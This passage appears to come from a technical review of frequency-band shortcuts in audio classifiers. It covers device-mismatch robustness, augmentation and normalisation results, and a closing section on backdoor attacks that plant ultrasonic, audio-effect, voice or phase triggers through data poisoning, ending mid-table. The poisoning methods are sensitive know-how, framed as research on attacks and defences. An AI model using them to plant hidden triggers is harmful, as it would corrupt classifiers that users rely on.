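Şirin and colleagues also compared three pretrained image networks on ground surfaces. They kept each network's weights fixed and trained only a final layer:

| Network | Parameters | Effect of removing low components |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv2 | 86 million | Accuracy rose by up to 1.5% on familiar data and 4% on corrupted data |
| DINOv3 | 840 million | Familiar-data accuracy stayed stable at first, then fell |
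| CLIP | 151 million | Familiar-data accuracy fell sharply |

The task was the same, so most of the difference must come from the pretrained networks. Şirin and colleagues suggest that CLIP relies on low frequencies because it was trained to match pictures with broad written descriptions, with little data augmentation. That is plausible, but the networks also differ in size and training data, so we can't tell which difference matters. A better-controlled test would pretrain one architecture on the same recordings with different objectives.

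Pretraining also doesn't determine which band a network relies on, since a classifier can use the same encoder in different ways. *VeriSpoof* (Xiao and Dang, 2026) describes a speech deepfake detector that combines a speech-recognition encoder with a language model. Changing how the detector used the encoder's features, while leaving the encoder unchanged, reduced the equal error rate on ASVspoof 5 from 9.6% to 3.1%. Swapping the language model changed the error rate by only 0.5 points. These results are not broken down by band, but they suggest that a pretrained encoder can contain evidence that a particular detector fails to extract.

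### How accidental cues enter audio datasets

A cue predicts the label only if something about the dataset ties the two together. Patients and healthy speakers may record in different rooms, as in the Alzheimer's data, or one class may come from files that were compressed or converted from a lower sampling rate. File-format cues have almost every advantage discussed above. If every fake clip lacks energy above 8 kHz and every real clip has some, the cue is perfectly reliable, can be detected with one threshold, and is present throughout the clip. Taking the logarithm also makes the difference large.

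Rubio and colleagues show how to look for such cues before training. They measured eleven simple properties of real and fake speech, including the length of silences and the energy of the signal, and calculated how much the real and fake distributions of each property overlapped. The properties of the silences separated the classes well in ASVspoof 2019, but hardly at all in the ASVspoof 5 evaluation set, whose makers had trimmed silences and normalised energy.

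The detectors used the silences. Adding four seconds of noise to the end of every ASVspoof 2019 test recording raised one detector's detection cost from 0.004 to about 0.18, although the speech was unchanged. (Noise at the start raised it more, but the detectors accept only about four seconds of audio, so the noise may have pushed the speech out of the input.) For a version also trained on ASVspoof 5, the cost still rose from 0.006 to about 0.09. The extra training data reduced the problem but did not remove it, because the new recordings contained the same bias. More data would presumably have the same effect on a band cue if the new recordings came from the same equipment.

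### Planted cues in audio

Of the planted cues, the pink noise that Vielhaben and colleagues added to spoken zeros comes closest to a single band, but they report it at only one strength. *The Watermark Shortcut* describes a more realistic case. Companies increasingly add inaudible watermarks to synthetic speech, and a detector trained on watermarked fakes and unmarked real speech learned to treat the watermark as a sign that speech was fake. Watermarking real voices raised its equal error rate from 16% to 75%, which is worse than chance. A network can therefore learn to rely on an inaudible cue that appears in only one class, though a watermark is not necessarily confined to one band.

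Shim, González Hautamäki and colleagues (2023) describe a general method for planting cues in two-class audio tasks by altering the two classes differently in both training and test data. Depending on how the training and test alterations match, a detector can become nearly perfect or do worse than chance. The researchers know the settings of each alteration, so they can regress the detector's scores on those settings to estimate how much each one matters. The same method could use a filter or narrow-band noise as the alteration to measure how reliance on a band cue grows with the cue's strength.

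Bolaños and colleagues provide the best audio evidence that a cue's predictive value isn't enough to make a network use it. In each of their five pairs of sounds, every training clip of the target class contained the accompanying sound and no clip of the other classes did. All five cues were therefore equally reliable, yet the network showed no sign of using the clock that accompanied the dogs. The clock didn't make the task easier either, since recall was 0.791 with it in both training and test clips and 0.856 with it in neither. The network used a fixed pretrained encoder and averaged its features over time, so brief ticks may have been too faint by the time they reached the trainable layers. That would fit the front-end or pretraining explanation, but the experiment wasn't designed to test either.

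*SpurAudio* varies the strength of a cue more directly. In its tasks, a model learns classes from one or five examples each, and in the harder versions a test clip more often shares its background with the examples of a different class. Accuracy falls with each increase in this overlap. However, the cues are whole background sounds, and the overlap changes in the examples and test clips, not in the original training data. To test frequency bands, researchers could add the same narrow-band noise to, say, 60%, 80% and 95% of one class's training clips, then repeat the experiment with the noise in a different band.

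## What happens when recording conditions change the spectrum, and which designs help?

Telephones, microphones, rooms and weather all change the spectrum of a recording, so a band that predicts the label in the training data may be weaker, missing or full of noise when someone uses the classifier. The most closely measured case is recognising places from their sound. One network was 79.6% accurate on its main recording device but only about 62% accurate on three devices absent from training. Normalising each frequency band raised accuracy on those three devices to about 71%, though this can also erase part of what distinguishes one place from another.

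### Ordinary conditions as filters

A microphone responds more strongly to some frequencies than to others. If H(k) is its gain at frequency k and X(m, k) is the spectrogram of the sound that reaches it, the recorded spectrogram is approximately

|Y(m, k)| = |H(k)| · |X(m, k)|

Logarithms turn the multiplication into an addition:

20 · log₁₀|Y(m, k)| = 20 · log₁₀|X(m, k)| + 20 · log₁₀|H(k)|

The last term doesn't depend on the time m, so the microphone adds the same number of decibels to every column of a given row. One that halves the amplitude at 5 kHz lowers that row by 6 dB from start to finish. (This holds as long as the microphone's response to a click dies away well within one analysis window.)

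Surroundings filter sound too. Nam, Kim and Park (2021), in *FilterAugment*, point out that high frequencies fade faster than low ones as sound travels through air, that they bend less easily around obstacles, and that early reflections from walls colour the sound. Other conditions don't fit the model of one gain per frequency:

| Condition | Effect on a log spectrogram | Can a fixed correction for each row undo it? |
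| --- | --- | --- |
| Microphone | Adds a constant to each row | Yes, unless the row has sunk into noise |
| Room | Early reflections add a constant to each row, and long echoes smear sounds across columns | Only the first part |
| Telephone channel | Empties the rows above about 4 kHz, and often the lowest ones | No |
| Lossy codec | Drops or coarsens faint components, which change from moment to moment | Only partly |
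| Wind or traffic | Adds energy, mostly to low rows | No |

Noise masks differences between recordings by filling the quiet rows of the spectrogram. Suppose a low-frequency row is at −50 dB in a recording of a bus and at −70 dB in one of a park. Wind at −40 dB in both recordings raises these levels to about −39.6 and −40.0 dB. The 20 dB difference shrinks to 0.4 dB, and changing the gain afterwards can't restore it.

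### Accuracy from device to device

The main evidence comes from the DCASE challenges, annual competitions on everyday sounds. Kim, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Generalization with Relaxed Instance Frequency-wise Normalization for Multi-device Acoustic Scene Classification*, used the TAU Urban Acoustic Scenes 2020 Mobile collection, which contains ten-second clips of ten kinds of scene in European cities. Device A is a high-quality recorder, and B and C are consumer devices. The organisers made S1 to S6 by passing device A's recordings through the impulse responses of other devices. (An impulse response is a device's response to a very short click, and it contains the gain at every frequency.)

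Of the 13,962 training clips, 10,215 came from device A and about 750 from each of B, C, S1, S2 and S3. The other three devices appeared only in the test. The table compares Kim and colleagues' network with the official 2025 baseline from *Low-Complexity Acoustic Scene Classification with Device Information in the DCASE 2025 Challenge* (Schmid, Primus and colleagues, 2025).

| Device | In training? | 2022 network | 2025 baseline | 2025 baseline, fine-tuned for each known device |
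| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Yes | 79.6% | 62.8% | 64.0% |
| B | Yes | 70.8% | 52.9% | 55.9% |
| C | Yes | 74.3% | 54.2% | 59.1% |
| S1 | Yes | 69.8% | 48.5% | 48.7% |
| S2 | Yes | 66.2% | 47.3% | 48.7% |
| S3 | Yes | 72.8% | 52.9% | 52.7% |
| S4 | No | 63.6% | 48.1% | 48.1% |
| S5 | No | 63.3% | 47.2% | 47.2% |
| S6 | No | 59.2% | 42.6% | 42.6% |

The 2025 baseline had to label one-second clips, train on a quarter of the data and fit in 128 kB of memory, so its lower figures don't mean that the field went backwards. But the gap between device A and S6 is about 20 points in both years, even though the 2025 baseline used a remedy for device mismatch.

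Earlier challenges had similar gaps. The baseline in *Acoustic scene classification in DCASE 2020 Challenge* (2020), which had no such remedy, reached 70.6% accuracy on device A and 39% to 48% on unseen devices. The next year's entries averaged 72.45% on device A and 48.66% on a GoPro camera absent from training, according to *Low-complexity acoustic scene classification for multi-device audio* (2021). Accuracy fell less on recordings from unfamiliar cities than on recordings from unfamiliar devices.

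The simulated devices show that filtering alone can cause a loss, because their clips are device A's recordings with a different frequency response. It is unclear whether reliance on particular bands causes these losses, since a new response changes every frequency band at once and Kim and colleagues didn't test which bands their network used. The network may have relied on one altered band, or the whole spectral shape may have been unfamiliar. Applying S6's gain to device A's clips one band at a time could show whether a single band accounts for most of the 20-point loss.

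Whatever the mechanism, classifiers are much more accurate on a device when their training data include recordings from it. When Kim and colleagues left devices B and C out of training, accuracy fell from 70.8% to 41.4% on B and from 74.3% to 54.2% on C.

Accuracy can fall further when more than the recording device changes. Gong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Mosquito acoustic identification at unseen recording sites*, studied about 271,000 wingbeat recordings of nine species. The published baseline had a balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged across species) of 0.881 under familiar recording conditions and 0.175 under new ones. Guessing would give 0.111. Each new condition could combine a different site, recorder and enclosure, so the drop is not purely spectral. One condition also supplied 97.9% of the clips, which left the classifier little chance to learn what varies between sites.

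### Filtering the training audio

The most direct remedy is to apply the expected filters to the training data. Each clip gets a low-pass or high-pass filter with a random cutoff and keeps its label. If half the training clips lack everything above 4 kHz, a cue above 4 kHz can't reduce the error on those clips, so training still pushes the network to use lower frequencies. The filter must be equally likely for every class, or it becomes a new shortcut.

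Random cutoffs imitate telephones and low sampling rates. *Device-Robust Acoustic Scene Classification via Impulse Response Augmentation* (Morocutti, Schmid and colleagues, 2023) imitates microphones by filtering some of device A's training clips, each with one of 66 recorded impulse responses, many of them from vintage microphones. The paper compares this with Freq-MixStyle, explained below, which mixes the band statistics of different recordings. Each cell in the table gives accuracy on one-second clips, first for unseen devices and then for device A.

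| Network | No remedy | Impulse responses | Freq-MixStyle | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CP-ResNet, about 4 million parameters | 48.3% / 70.8% | 52.9% / 70.9% | 57.9% / 71.7% | 59.3% / 69.2% |
| Small CP-ResNet, under 128,000 | 43.1% / 67.5% | 47.2% / 66.0% | 45.9% / 66.5% | 49.3% / 65.0% |
| PaSST, 85 million, pretrained | 55.9% / 71.8% | 58.5% / 71.6% | 58.0% / 71.8% | 59.2% / 70.2% |

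Using both remedies gave the best result on unseen devices for all three networks, and the worst result on device A. With ten-second clips, the small network gained 3 points on unseen devices and lost 5 on device A.

PaSST needed the remedies least. On ten-second clips from unseen devices, it scored 74.3% without any remedy, compared with 61.3% for CP-ResNet, and using both remedies left its score unchanged. A plausible reason is that PaSST was pretrained on AudioSet, a large collection of YouTube clips recorded with many kinds of equipment, but it is also a larger network than CP-ResNet and of a different type.

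Training on random filters prepares a network for typical changes rather than the worst possible ones. Dettmer and colleagues used small gain changes to break models that had already been trained with random masking and random volume changes. They then trained PaSST on the most damaging filters their search could find. This made it much more robust to such filters, up to about the strength used in training, but slightly less accurate on unaltered clips. Training took up to ten times as long. That may be worthwhile where someone might deliberately choose a filter to fool the classifier, but a microphone's response isn't chosen for that purpose.

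### Masking rows and changing their level

*SpecAugment* (2019) introduced a cheaper method for speech recognition, which edits the spectrogram instead of the waveform. Besides hiding stretches of time and warping the time axis, it masks a random group of neighbouring frequency rows. *SpecAugment on Large Scale Datasets* (2019) gives the rule for a spectrogram with ν rows:

1. Draw a mask height f between 0 and a chosen maximum F.
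2. Draw a starting row f₀ from [0, ν − f).
3. Mask the rows in [f₀, f₀ + f).

The original version fills the masked rows with the spectrogram's average value.

SpecAugment's rule for placing frequency masks covers the edges of the spectrum less often than the middle. With 64 rows, a mask eight rows high has 56 possible positions. Eight of them cover a given row in the middle, one covers the bottom row, and none covers the top row. SpecAugment is therefore least likely to hide cues at the edges, such as infrasound or a codec's cutoff just below the Nyquist limit. Anyone who suspects such a cue should mask the edge rows deliberately.

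Frequency masking still often helps. In *Frame-level SpecAugment for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks in Hybrid ASR Systems* (2020), it improved speech recognition more than either time masking or time warping. *Acoustic Scene Classification Using CNN-GRU Model Without Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that it was particularly effective in a model that also used Freq-MixStyle and impulse responses.

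FilterAugment changes the level of bands without removing them. It splits the log-mel spectrogram into a few random bands and adds a random number of decibels to each:

x′(k, t) = x(k, t) + w(k)

This is the microphone equation with a made-up response. In the step version, w is constant within each band. In the linear version, it slopes smoothly from one band boundary to the next. For detecting household sounds, the best settings used two to five bands in the step version and three to six in the linear one, with boosts or cuts of up to 6 dB. These changes resemble the effect of a different microphone or room, but not that of a telephone channel.

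The results depend on the network. The table shows the sum of the two detection scores reported in the 2021 paper and in a later analysis, *Towards Understanding of Frequency Dependence on Sound Event Detection* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2025). A higher sum is better.

| Augmentation | 2021 network | Simpler network in the 2025 analysis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.985 | 0.921 |
| Frequency masking | 1.006 | 0.882 |
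| FilterAugment, step | 1.046 | 0.916 |
| FilterAugment, linear | 1.049 | 0.936 |

In the 2021 results, every method helped, and linear FilterAugment raised the total score by 6.5%. In the simpler network, frequency masking lowered the total score by about 4%, step FilterAugment made almost no difference, and linear FilterAugment raised it by less than 2%. The 2021 figures are the best of six trained models, and the later study also reports maximum scores, so small differences may be due to chance. In speaker verification, FilterAugment reduced the equal error rate only from 1.29% to 1.22%.

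A separate comparison in the 2025 analysis found that FilterAugment improved the overall score by 5% but worsened detection of cats, dogs and electric shavers. Nam and colleagues attribute this to the narrow frequency peaks of these sounds. A narrow band may be the right evidence for these classes. If a shaver's motor is recognisable mainly from two or three lines in the spectrum, training the network to rely less on those lines can make detection worse.

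Both papers say that FilterAugment makes a network use a wider range of frequencies, but neither removes bands from the test audio to check. The 2025 analysis relies on heat maps of the spectrogram regions that influence the network. With the linear version of FilterAugment, the average squared difference between heat map and spectrogram fell from 0.2244 to 0.2212, a change the paper calls subtle.

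### Normalising each band

Since a microphone adds a constant to each row, subtracting each row's average over the recording should remove it. Kim and colleagues also divide by the row's standard deviation:

x̂(k, t) = (x(k, t) − μ_k) / σ_k

This invented example uses two microphones and compares two rows of a spectrogram at two moments in time. The second microphone is 12 dB less sensitive than the first at 5 kHz.

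| Recording | 200 Hz row | 5 kHz row | Both rows after subtracting their averages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tram, first microphone | −30, −34 dB | −50, −54 dB | +2, −2 dB |
| Tram, second microphone | −30, −34 dB | −62, −66 dB | +2, −2 dB |
| Park, first microphone | −50, −54 dB | −30, −34 dB | +2, −2 dB |

Normalisation makes the two tram recordings identical, as intended, but it also makes the park recording identical to them. The tram rumbles and the park is full of birdsong, but both sounds are steady throughout the clips, so normalisation removes the difference. With only one recording, the method can't separate a row's loudness due to the microphone from its loudness due to the place.

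Real scenes also differ in how their sounds change over time, so normalisation seldom erases everything. Still, Kim and colleagues found the same conflict in their data. They trained small classifiers on the averages and standard deviations of the frequency rows, and these statistics were informative about both the device and the scene. Their solution, relaxed instance frequency-wise normalisation, blends two versions of the spectrogram:

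output = λ · LN(x) + (1 − λ) · IFN(x)

IFN is the row-by-row normalisation above. LN subtracts one average from the whole spectrogram and divides by one standard deviation, which leaves the differences between rows in place. With λ = 0.5, the 200 Hz row in the example averages about +0.5 for the tram and −0.5 for the park, so the two scenes are distinct again. In a real spectrogram with many rows, part of the microphone's effect on the spectrum also returns.

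The next table compares methods on the same network, with averages over the six devices in training and the three that weren't.

| Normalisation | Seen devices | Unseen devices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 72.3% | 62.0% |
| Subtract and divide by training-set statistics for each row | 73.2% | 62.5% |
| PCEN (division by a running average) | 69.7% | 67.7% |
| Freq-MixStyle | 73.2% | 67.7% |
| Normalise each row of each recording (λ = 0) | 72.6% | 69.4% |
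| Relaxed version (λ = 0.5) | 75.4% | 70.8% |
| One average for the whole spectrogram (λ = 1) | 73.0% | 60.9% |

Full normalisation hardly changed the average across seen devices, but the score on one of them, device C, fell from 74.3% to 67.8%. The relaxed version avoided this drop and also did better on unseen devices.

Many systems standardise spectrograms as in the second row of the table. Purwins and colleagues recommend standardising each band because typical values differ so much between bands. But if the averages and standard deviations come from the training set, they can't cancel the effect of a microphone that wasn't used to record that set.

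Freq-MixStyle varies the statistics instead of removing them. For a clip a and a randomly chosen partner b, it normalises each row of a and then gives it a mixture of both clips' statistics:

x′ = σ_mix · (x − μ_a) / σ_a + μ_mix, with μ_mix = λμ_a + (1 − λ)μ_b

*Joint Feature and Output Distillation for Low-complexity Acoustic Scene Classification* (2025) describes mixing the standard deviations in the same way and drawing λ from a Beta distribution. If the row averages −32 dB in one clip and −52 dB in the other, λ = 0.7 gives −38 dB. The other clip may come from a different scene while the label stays the same, so this method also discourages the network from using a scene's real spectral shape, though less than full normalisation does.

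A few recordings from the new device make a more careful correction possible. *Spectrum Correction* (Kośmider, 2021) needs very few examples to correct for the differences between devices' frequency responses. One version uses recordings of the same sounds made on several devices, and a second does without them. Because matched recordings capture the same scene, any difference between their spectra must come from the device, so correcting for it preserves the spectral differences between scenes such as a tram and a park. The method won the mismatched-device part of the 2019 challenge with 75% accuracy.

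*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Acoustic Scene Classification Using Band-Wise Statistics Matching* (Mezza, Habets and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that needs no matched recordings, labels or retraining. It adjusts the new device's recordings so that each frequency band has the same mean and variance as in the training data. This should work best when the new recordings contain a similar mix of scenes to the training data. If they all came from parks, the correction would remove some of what makes them sound like parks.

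### Restricting or dividing the frequency axis

Some designs limit the receptive field, the part of the input that can affect a single unit. In a stack of ten convolutional layers with 3 × 3 filters and no downsampling, a unit in the last layer is affected by only 21 rows of a spectrogram, so it can't combine rumble at the bottom with hiss at the top. CP-ResNet and CP-Mobile both limit the receptive field, and five of the twelve teams in the 2025 challenge used CP-Mobile.

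This can prevent a network from memorising complete spectra, but it does little to prevent frequency shortcuts. Mains hum fits inside 21 rows, and the final layer can give any weight to the units that detect it. The device results don't isolate the effect either, since CP-ResNet lost more than 20 points between device A and the unseen devices on both clip lengths.

An ordinary convolution also applies the same small filter at every height of the spectrogram, although a pattern at 200 Hz may mean something different at 5 kHz. Nam and colleagues tested three ways for a household-sound detector to treat frequencies differently:

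| Design | Change in score |
| --- | --- |
| A separate filter for each row | −14.7% |
| A fixed mixture of shared filters for each row | +3.7% |
| A mixture of shared filters that depends on the sound | +9.0% |

Neighbouring rows of a spectrogram have a lot in common, and separate filters have to learn these shared patterns again for each row. The most flexible design helped most with sounds that change over time, but it made blenders and vacuum cleaners harder to detect. Adding FilterAugment brought the total gain to 11.6%.

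SubSpectralNet, the scene classifier described earlier, divides the spectrogram into parts and processes each with a separate network. In principle, a filter that ruins one band then leaves the other parts usable. But a layer that combines the parts can still learn to depend on the strongest one, unless training sometimes switches that part off. The gains from dividing the spectrum were measured in ordinary tests, so they don't show whether it helps with new devices.

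### Learned filterbanks

LEAF, from 2021, replaces the fixed mel filters with ones the network can adjust during training. Each is a short wave that fades in and out:

c(t) = e^(i2πνt) · (1 / (√(2π) · σ)) · e^(−t² / (2σ²))

Training can change the centre frequency ν and the duration σ, which determines the bandwidth. LEAF then applies PCEN, or per-channel energy normalisation, to the energy x(t) in each band:

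y(t) = (x(t) / (ε + m(t))^α + δ)^r − δ^r

Here m(t) is a running average of the band's recent energy, ε prevents division by zero, and δ and r control the compression. A microphone that raises the band by 20 dB also raises m(t) by 20 dB once the average has settled. With LEAF's starting value of α = 0.96, the division leaves only 4% of that change, or 0.8 dB.

In *EfficientLEAF* (2022), Schlüter and Gutenbrunner tested the parts separately. In place of PCEN, they took a logarithm and subtracted each band's median, then compared learned filters with fixed ones. The table gives accuracy.

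| Task | LEAF (learned filters, PCEN) | Learned filters, median subtraction | Fixed mel filters, median subtraction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spoken commands | 95.1% | 95.2% | 95.1% |
| Spoken language | 91.5% | 86.6% | 85.6% |
| Emotion | 50.2% | 60.2% | 58.8% |
| Musical instrument | 69.2% | 71.7% | 72.1% |
| Musical pitch | 92.2% | 92.4% | 91.9% |
| Bird species | 42.3% | 42.9% | 39.9% |

With the same normalisation, learned filters were at most 3 points better than fixed ones, and changing the normalisation made a larger difference on some tasks. The learned filters also stayed close to their initial settings. Training alone is therefore unlikely to make a learnable front end ignore a misleading band, especially if the band reduces the training error. Median subtraction improved results on some tasks and worsened them on others, so Schlüter and Gutenbrunner gave the network both the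 original and the normalised sequences, much as Kim and colleagues blend two versions. These experiments didn't test recordings from unfamiliar devices.

### Removing a suspect band

If a band has nothing to do with the task, the simplest remedy is to delete it from both training and test audio. Rodríguez-Algarra's genre classifiers lost little accuracy when he filtered infrasound out of both. (Removing low spatial frequencies even improved some image classifiers.)

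But a filter may only weaken the band, and a classifier can relearn the cue from what is left. Deleting the band's rows or overwriting them with a constant is safer. Lowering the sampling rate removes everything above the new Nyquist limit but doesn't correct uneven gains below it. Kim and colleagues had downsampled all their audio to 16 kHz, and their network still lost 16 to 20 points on the unseen devices.

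### Which remedies hold up now

The best entry in the 2025 scene challenge scored 61.5% on the final evaluation, against 53.2% for the baseline. It combined recorded impulse responses, a large pretrained network as a teacher, extra scene recordings and separate fine-tuning for each known device. Pretraining on the extra recordings added 3.4 points to one convolutional network and 6.1 to another in development tests, but little or nothing to transformers. Six of the eleven teams that beat the baseline used impulse responses. Fine-tuning the baseline for each device raised its average by only 1.2 points, and this method can't help with a device that has no recordings to train on.

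Gong and colleagues' mosquito tests give more reason for caution. Training a small classifier on the output of Perch 2.0, a pretrained bioacoustic network that they kept fixed, raised balanced accuracy under new recording conditions from 0.175 to 0.305. Sampling all recording conditions equally often, a common remedy for unbalanced data, lowered Perch's score by 0.071 but raised that of a weak speech representation by 0.034. In a separate comparison, retraining the whole network reduced accuracy from 0.241 to 0.215. Of the five extra training terms they tried, only a penalty on feature differences between recording conditions had a clear effect.

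That study covers one dataset, but *Device Invariance using Domain Adaptation on Acoustic Scene Classification* (2026) reaches the compatible conclusion that the right adaptation method may depend on the features, based on experiments with several devices. A method that helped a small network trained from scratch may have no effect on a large pretrained one, or make it worse.

The main trade-off is that a network that relies on many bands can tolerate the loss of one, but it may make less use of strong evidence. Accuracy on device A fell when Morocutti and colleagues combined their two remedies, and cats and dogs became harder to detect with FilterAugment. Relying on more bands can also introduce new spurious cues, because a network trained to depend less on one band may start using a codec trace or a recorder's hiss in another. Similarly, when altered textures weakened the zebra shortcut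 in image classifiers, a stronger one for Siamese cats appeared.

### A short test routine

1. **Compare the files before training.** Plot the average spectrum for each class, device and source, from 0 Hz to the Nyquist limit. Look for empty bands, cutoffs and hum that follow the label.
2. **Hold out a whole device or site.** Report accuracy for each device and each class, since an overall average can hide a failure. Keep the decision threshold fixed.
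3. **Simulate the expected conditions on the test set.** Include telephone bandwidth, the codecs in use, several microphone responses, room echo and low-frequency noise, one at a time.
4. **Find the band behind any loss.** Change the gain of one band at a time, then remove it, then replace it with the same band from another recording of the same class.
5. **Choose a remedy for that fault.** For uneven gain, try relaxed normalisation, Freq-MixStyle or impulse responses. For missing bands, try random low-pass and high-pass filters. For noise, add noise. If the band is irrelevant to the task, delete it from training and test audio alike.
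6. **Retrain with at least three random seeds and repeat steps 2 to 4.** Check that familiar devices and narrow-band classes haven't got worse, and that the network hasn't moved to another suspicious band.

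## What do backdoors with spectral triggers show, and what stops them?

A backdoor is a shortcut that someone plants on purpose. The attacker adds a cue, called the trigger, to a small share of the training clips and gives those clips a label the attacker chooses. The network learns to link the trigger with that label, just as it would learn an accidental correlation. It then classifies ordinary recordings correctly but gives the attacker's label whenever the trigger is present. A spectral trigger might be a tone, a filter or some other change to the spectrum.

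The pink noise added to spoken zeros, described earlier, worked in almost the same way, except that the noisy training clips really were zeros, so every label was correct. Security researchers call this a clean-label attack. More often, the attacker also changes the labels.

A backdoor alters the model through its training, so the same trigger works on many inputs, whereas an adversarial change, such as the single-frequency edits that flipped genre labels, alters one input after training and leaves the model unchanged.

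Attack success rates in this literature are usually over 90%, with very little poisoned data. The 1 − p rule described earlier helps explain why, because a clip has more influence on the network's weights when the network assigns its label a lower probability, p. An ordinary clip with p = 0.98 has an influence of 0.02. A clip of the word "up" relabelled "off" might have p = 0.001 and an influence of 0.999, about 50 times as much. Eighty such clips have about as much influence as 4,000 ordinary ones, and the trigger is the only thing they all share. In a clean-label attack, the network can already predict the label from the speech, so p is high and learning the trigger raises it only slightly. This fits the finding that clean-label attacks need more poisoned data or stronger triggers.

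### A tone above human hearing

In *Can You Hear It?*, Koffas, Conti and colleagues (2021) used a 21 kHz tone as the backdoor trigger for networks that recognise one-second spoken commands. They assumed an attacker who can add a few poisoned clips to the training set but knows nothing about the network. They trained two convolutional networks (CNNs) and an LSTM, a recurrent network, and repeated each experiment 15 times. The table shows accuracy on clean test clips.

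| Network | Commands | No poisoning | Most poisoned clips in the comparison | Poisoned share of training data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small CNN | 10 | 90.13% | 90.14% | 0.59% |
| Small CNN | 30 | 87.58% | 87.47% | 0.21% |
| Large CNN | 10 | 95.71% | 95.85% | 0.59% |
| Large CNN | 30 | 95.14% | 93.52% | 0.21% |
| LSTM | 10 | 91.27% | 90.72% | 1.2% |
| LSTM | 30 | 91.45% | 91.77% | 0.4% |

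Poisoning less than 1% of the data brought the attack success rate close to 100% for the CNNs. The LSTM was harder to attack, and longer tones worked better. A user would see no meaningful loss of accuracy, except in the large CNN with 30 commands, where results varied a lot between runs.

The experiment gave the tone an unusual advantage because the clean clips were empty above 8 kHz. The speech was originally sampled at 16 kHz, and Koffas and colleagues converted it to 44.1 kHz so that the files could hold the trigger. If the front end's 40 mel bands are evenly spaced up to 22.05 kHz, 11 of them are centred in the empty region, and the tone falls in the highest one. This makes the tone a very simple and reliable cue. Speech recorded at 44.1 kHz would have some noise above 8 kHz, which might make the trigger harder to learn.

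A system that samples audio at 16 kHz can't receive this 21 kHz tone if it first filters out frequencies above its 8 kHz Nyquist limit. Without the filter, the tone would fold down to 5 kHz (21 − 16). Microphone distortion can also turn ultrasound into lower frequencies before the audio reaches any digital filter, though this experiment didn't use that effect.

A later comparison in *Towards Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against Speech Recognition via Elements of Sound* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) needs care for the same reason. It reports success rates of 95% to 99% for an "ultrasonic" trigger in a dataset described as sampled at 16 kHz, a rate too low to capture ultrasound. The researchers may have raised the sampling rate without mentioning it, or the tone may have folded down to an audible frequency. Listeners rated all of the clips with this trigger as natural, so the first explanation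 is more likely.

### Triggers within the audible range

Other attackers hide the trigger among frequencies that the classifier needs. *Going in Style* (Koffas, Pajola and colleagues, 2022) tested an attack called JingleBack, which used six combinations of guitar effects, including distortion, chorus and pitch shifting, as triggers. With up to 1% of the training clips poisoned, the attack succeeded up to 96% of the time. The average F1-score on clean speech fell by only 0.24 points, though one model's fell by 4.87.

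These triggers are audible. Listeners identified the word in 95% of unaltered clips and in 45% to 89% of altered ones, depending on the effect. The effects also caused errors in unpoisoned models. One of the most effective triggers made three such models misclassify 43%, 70% and 51% of clips, so an attacker who only wants mistakes may not need a backdoor. The paper doesn't report how often unpoisoned models chose the target label, which is the baseline for the 96%. With 30 possible labels, that baseline is probably low unless the altered clips all push a model towards the same default answer.

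Cai and colleagues used changes to the voice as triggers. One trigger raises the pitch of the whole clip and hides a short high tone under the loudest part. The other converts the speech to a different person's timbre, the quality that distinguishes two voices at the same pitch. Both worked on four kinds of network with 1% of the data poisoned, and clean accuracy fell by less than 1 percentage point. When the networks were trained with the pitch change alone, the attack succeeded 73% to 86% of the time.

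It is less clear whether people would notice the trigger. Ten listeners judged 98% of the pitch-shifted clips natural, but they heard only five clips per attack. When another group applied the pitch trigger to longer speech, its average score on an automatic quality predictor was 1.3, compared with 4.1 for clean speech.

### Delays that leave the overall spectrum unchanged

That other group built a trigger from phase. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GDBACK*, passed recordings through an all-pass filter, which delays some frequencies more than others without making any of them louder or quieter. If H(f) is the filter's response and X(f) the spectrum of the whole recording, then

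Y(f) = H(f) · X(f), with |H(f)| = 1, so |Y(f)| = |X(f)|

The delay at each frequency depends on how quickly the phase φ of the filter changes there:

τ(f) = −(1/2π) · dφ/df

An ideal version of the trigger would not show up in a plot of the average spectrum over the whole clip. Two of the three networks in the study take spectral features, which normally discard phase, but they can probably still detect the trigger because a spectrogram uses short windows. With the published settings, the delay peaks at about 12 ms near 4 kHz, enough to move energy from one 10 ms column to the next. This hardly changes the total energy in each frequency row, but it shifts that energy in time relative to the neighbouring rows.

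The task was to identify one of 251 speakers, and the attacker could alter and relabel 5% of the training data. The attack's success rate ranged from 94.7% to 99.7% across two datasets and three networks, and clean accuracy stayed within 1.6 points of unpoisoned models. A test on one backdoored network supports the phase explanation. The network classified 99.8% of clips with only the trigger's phase as the target speaker, compared with 0.3% of clips with only its magnitude and 0.2% of clean clips. Undoing the delay reduced the rate to 0.1%.

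The network had also learned a particular filter, since moving the delay up or down in frequency by 500 Hz reduced the attack's success rate from 98.7% to 1.5% or less. The network relies on a band as narrow as any described so far, although the trigger is not in the band's average level.

| Trigger | What it changes | Task and poisoned share | Success rate | Would removing an unused band stop it? |
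| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ultrasonic tone | Energy above human hearing | Commands, under 1% | Close to 100% for CNNs | Yes, if the filter comes before sampling |
| JingleBack | Audible effects over much of the spectrum | Commands, up to 1% | Up to 96% | No |
| Pitch and hidden tone | Pitch, plus a short high sound | Commands, 1% | 90–97% | Only the added sound, at best |
| Timbre | The character of the voice | Commands, 1% | 92–99.6% | No |
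| GDBack | The timing of frequencies around 4 kHz | Speaker identity, 5% | 95–99.7% | No, because speech uses that band too |

### What filtering and resampling achieve

In that experiment, removing everything above 8 kHz should stop the ultrasonic attack without affecting the clean speech, which had nothing in that range. This is an inference from how sampling works, because Koffas and colleagues suggested a low-pass filter but didn't test any defence. In music, the same filter would remove real content.

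The filter belongs in both training and use. Filtering only the training clips prevents the network from learning the tone but leaves it exposed to unfamiliar ultrasound later. Filtering only during use works only if the filter weakens a trigger the network has already learned enough to stop it working. Filtering doesn't correct the wrong labels on the poisoned clips, but these clips make up well under 1% of the data, so they should do little harm.

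Filtering worked poorly against a trigger inside the speech band. Xiong and colleagues tried four kinds of preprocessing at test time, without retraining. Each cell gives accuracy on clean speech, then attack success.

| Preprocessing | ECAPA-TDNN | x-vector | RawNet3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
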